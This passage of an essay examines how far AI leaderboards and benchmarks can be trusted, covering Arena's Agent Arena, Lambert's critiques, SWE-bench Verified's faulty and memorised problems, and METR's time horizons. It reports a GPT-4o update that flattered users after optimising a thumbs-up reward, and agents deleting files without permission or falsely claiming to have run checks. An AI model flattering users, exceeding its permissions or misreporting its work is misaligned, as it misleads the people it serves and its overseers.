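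Arena's funding complicates the enforcement of its rules. The 2024 policy stated that gifts alone funded the site. Arena now supports itself by selling evaluations to businesses and AI laboratories, and in October 2026 it announced a $200 million investment that valued it at $3.1 billion. The companies it would have to remove from the ranking are therefore potential customers. Arena also has a strong reason to be strict, since customers would have little reason to pay for evaluations from a site known for fake scores, but the 2026 rules depend on its willingness to remove a client from the ranking.

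### Measuring what agents do

On 4 June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, a ranking that doesn't use battles. It tracks sessions in which people use AI agents for their own work, such as writing software or researching a question. The site picks the main model for each session at random, so Arena can treat the sessions as a randomised trial and estimate how much each model improves the results compared with an average choice.

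The launch version combined five signals. Two measure users' approval, based on whether they click to confirm that a task succeeded and whether they praise the work more often than they complain. A third records whether the agent fixes a mistake after a user corrects it. The other two measure how long the agent takes to recover from a failed command and how often it calls a tool that doesn't exist. These two don't depend on the user's opinion, so emoticons can't improve them.

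The new signals also had faults. The score for accepting corrections at first gave models more chances to earn credit when they made more mistakes, and gave no credit to models that were right the first time. Arena changed the score on 30 September 2026 to judge every turn. Two weeks later, it replaced the recovery score, which had also ignored agents that never failed, with a measure of failures per command. That October, it also introduced an Alignment Index based on 90,000 sessions, which tracks failures such as deleting files without permission or falsely claiming to have made checks.

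A charming agent probably still has some advantage, since users' approval counts towards the total. Random assignment also can't show whether the model in a session is the one the company sells, so Agent Arena depends on honest labels as much as the original ranking did.

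## Why does Lambert think headline scores are a poor guide?

Lambert would have doubts about LMArena's ranking even if every company entered exactly the model it sold. In December 2023, when the site was less than a year old, he titled a post "Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing" ("evals" is short for evaluations). He has since also questioned what the scores can measure.

### Strangers with no instructions

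Lambert wrote most fully about LMArena in the May 2024 post in which he defended Llama 3. He wrote that anyone collecting human judgements needs to control who gives them and how, and that almost nothing else matters more. Companies that collect judgements for training write long instructions for their raters (one set from OpenAI runs to 16 pages), and someone new to collecting this data could expect to discard about a third of it. LMArena let anyone vote without signing in and told voters only to pick the better answer.

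By then the site ranked 92 models on more than 910,000 votes, and Lambert guessed that over 100,000 more were arriving each month. About 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no topic made up more than 1% of the total. The quality of the prompts varied. Some people asked reasonable questions about Python programming. One asked a Tülu model about the share of women in management and then whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Another told the model that it was a grocery store in Washington and that an interview was about to begin. Lambert advised anyone who relied on a score to read some of the prompts behind it.

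Careless votes probably do less damage than Lambert implied. If a fifth of voters chose at random, a model that should win 64% of its battles would win about 61%, and its lead of 100 points would shrink to about 79. The scores would be closer together but in the same order, and hundreds of thousands of votes are enough to detect a gap of that size. Lambert's concern about who votes is stronger, because a taste that most voters share doesn't average out, however many people vote. LMSYS had found that its voters mostly agreed with experts, but that was a year before Meta entered a model tuned to please those voters.

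Lambert also thought that LMArena gave developers too little feedback. A company that enters a model gets a rank, perhaps a few times a year, and few details about what the model did badly. He called the site a "luxury evaluation" for most developers, good for publicity but not much help in building anything. If their publicity departments wanted a model meant for business use to be tuned for a higher score, he suggested that developers use the prompts LMSYS had released to argue against it.

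Lambert made an exception for companies whose product is chat. Such a company can run A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results, but only on its own models. On LMArena, it can see how those models compare with rivals its customers could switch to with one click. Lambert considered this immensely valuable, and Meta was his best example of a company that should want it.

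Eleven months before Meta's variant came second, Lambert was less worried about cheating. He quoted the AI researcher Jim Fan's line "You can't game democracy" and called it mostly true. But he was already uneasy about how laboratories used the site. OpenAI had just entered an anonymous model called gpt2-chatbot, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had started tweeting about it. LMSYS told Lambert that the excitement was bringing in five to ten times the usual number of votes. Lambert accepted that LMSYS needed the votes, but he disliked seeing big laboratories in a position to manipulate "goodhearted academics".

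### The update that flattered its users

Three weeks after the Llama 4 launch, OpenAI had a related problem in its own training. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the updated model turned out to be sycophantic. Its responses flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, several reward signals rate the answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy down.

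In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspected that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict which thumb a user would click, and that the reward from this predictor was too easy for GPT-4o to maximize. People click thumbs-down when they are frustrated, but he had long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up. He argued that when training combines several rewards, the model will always optimize the simplest one.

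Lambert's post also discusses a point by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that it matters whether the person rating an answer is the person who asked the question. When one person does both, the result is probably sycophancy. LMArena's voters do both in every battle, so the site would probably reward some flattery even if its voters were careful and no company tuned a model for it.

OpenAI had tested the update fairly thoroughly. It scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and released it. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full return to the previous version, which took about a day.

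Lambert saw this as a failure of measurement. He estimated that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release, yet none of them tracked what went wrong. Researchers learn to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling, he wrote, and with so many measurements it is easy to assume they cover everything. OpenAI largely agreed, calling the launch "the wrong call" and promising to block future launches over a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests looked good.

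Lambert thought a simple error in training and testing had made OpenAI's model flattering. Well-respected people he knew thought OpenAI had done it on purpose and withdrew the model only because of the backlash, but people who shape models' behaviour at several laboratories had told him that keeping users hooked was not among their concerns. He saw the problem as structural, because each company tunes a single default model for an enormous variety of people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* makes the same point about ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

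Lambert is probably right about the motive, although lab staff would be unlikely to tell him otherwise. But the word "error" slightly understates OpenAI's responsibility. By its own account, OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and it launched the update without testing for it.

The expert testers noticed a real problem but didn't identify it. OpenAI reports that none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. It would help to know how often testers have had the same vague feeling about a model that turned out to be fine, but OpenAI gives no count.

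Honest labels would not have prevented any of this, because the users received exactly the model that had done well in the tests.

### Choosing a coding agent by using it

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, both designed as coding agents. In Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026), Lambert wrote that he "barely looked at the evaluation scores". He noticed that Opus did a bit better on search and that Codex used far fewer tokens per answer, but neither difference could convince him that a model was much better.

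Lambert compared Codex and Claude Opus by working with both for several days. Codex had improved more over its predecessor, which had regularly failed at basic tasks such as creating a new branch (a separate working copy of the code). It also seemed slightly better at finding bugs. But for routine tasks such as tidying a branch and submitting the changes, Codex needed more detailed instructions and might skip files or put things in odd places. Claude generally understood what he wanted. Both models sometimes ignored an instruction when he queued several. He rated Opus higher on usability and said he would certainly recommend Claude to people with little software experience.

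His main example of misleading scores was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When it came out in November 2025 with excellent results, most people felt that Google had retaken the lead, and a New York Times reporter asked whether it was taking its crown back. About two months later, Lambert wrote that Gemini had "effectively no impact" among the most advanced coding agents, where he expected the most dramatic progress.

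This example shows that Gemini 3's scores were a poor forecast of which model programmers would adopt, which many readers use such scores to predict. It is weaker evidence that the scores overstated the model's ability, because people choose a coding agent partly for the software around the model. Lambert himself credits much of Claude's lead to how pleasant Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is to use, so Gemini 3 might have deserved its scores and still lost to a better product.

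One expert's impressions are also difficult to check. Lambert published no list of tasks and no count of failures, and another programmer with different habits might reach the opposite verdict, as some already had. Many of his most trusted friends in AI swore by Codex, and he admitted that he hadn't been able to "unlock" what they saw in it. He also based his view of its coding edge partly on what other people had written. His impressions have been wrong before. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, he was sceptical of its bet on code because rivals' medal-winning mathematics results had distracted him.

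Lambert thinks scores have sometimes been useful. He wrote that users could easily feel the gains that benchmarks recorded around the releases of GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the models became more reliable and could do more. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out shortly before Llama 4, so by his account people still had good reason to take scores seriously when Meta advertised a score from a different version of Llama 4, which makes the substitution worse.

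### His doubts since February

Two months later, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that his confidence had fallen further, to "a relative minimum", and again cited Gemini 3. He explained that the subjects that matter for benchmarks change every 12 to 18 months, and that the industry measures a subject better the longer it stays in focus. He therefore expects measurement to improve when the pace of change slows. He thought the benchmarks for agents were in "a decent place". He objected more to reducing the gap between open and closed models to one number, because an average over about ten tests hides which abilities an open model lacks.

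Lambert quantifies some of these doubts in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from his course on post-training. While building the Olmo 3 models at Ai2, his team ran the same tests three times on each of 14 models. Scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, had a standard deviation of 1.48 points, so two runs of equally good models would commonly differ by about two points. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the standard deviation was 0.22 points. Lambert's rule is to treat a gap of about one point between scores in two press releases as noise. That threshold is too low for GPQA and, if the two laboratories ran MMLU identically, too high for MMLU.

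Testers rarely run a test identically, and differences in set-up can affect scores far more than noise does. On Terminal-Bench 2, in which agents carry out tasks through typed commands, GPT-5.2 gained between 6 and 15 points when testers gave it three to five times as long. Companies also don't disclose which public tests they worked towards during training. For important decisions, Lambert advises running your own tests and controlling the whole set-up, which is much more rigorous than going by feel. But he also says a thorough run of modern agent tests can cost over $100,000, so most people will have to rely on someone else's results.

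### How a coding test lost its value

Lambert's three cases are mostly about tests that measured the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified failed for other reasons. It has 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given a description of each problem and the unrepaired code, and succeeds if its repaired code passes hidden tests. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a checked version of an older benchmark, and laboratories routinely quoted scores on it when they launched a model.

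OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) appeared in the same month as Lambert's post on Opus and Codex. The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know why progress had slowed. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a detail missing from the description, such as a particular function name, and so rejected repairs that worked. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

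That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, only three points above the record.

Models could exceed that by remembering the answers, and some evidently had. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, it inferred an unstated requirement from what it recalled of the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce original fixes or details of the problem descriptions for some tasks. The projects are public, so models could have picked up this material without anyone intending to cheat.

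OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and the benchmark's page at Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the test itself, now carries the label "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found less memorisation. The research firm SemiAnalysis has since called SWE-bench Pro popular and problematic too.

The decline supports Lambert's conclusion about headline scores, but it also suggests that benchmarks could be repaired rather than abandoned, by writing new problems, keeping them private and checking the marking. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, similarly considers them fundamentally broken but still fixable in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

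### An outside measurement that still works

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has kept replacing its tasks as models become too capable for them. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Lambert uses METR's chart in his lecture.

METR's estimates gave a clearer result than Lambert expected from scores in February 2026. They were 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to the blog *AGI Progress Journal* (2026). The estimate for Opus, the model Lambert preferred, was more than twice the one for Codex. But Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking the Opus number literally, because the models had nearly exhausted the supply of hard tasks. Cotra put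 it at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. That range includes the estimate for Codex, so the tasks METR had then could not firmly separate the two models.

METR added much longer tasks for its November update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast but getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that on the original chart the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. At that rate, task length grows eightfold in a year, which should be detectable even in noisy measurements. METR can therefore tell this year's best models from last year's, even if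 it struggles to distinguish two released on the same day.

Outside analysts have examined METR's time-horizon method closely, which they can't do with Lambert's impressions. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

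METR also tried tasks that call for judgement, including one in which models had to design new evaluations for AI. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Three weeks earlier, Lambert had identified this as the skill his industry lacks. He wrote in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that laboratories have a clear, if expensive, method for raising benchmark scores but a much poorer method for creating benchmarks worth improving on.
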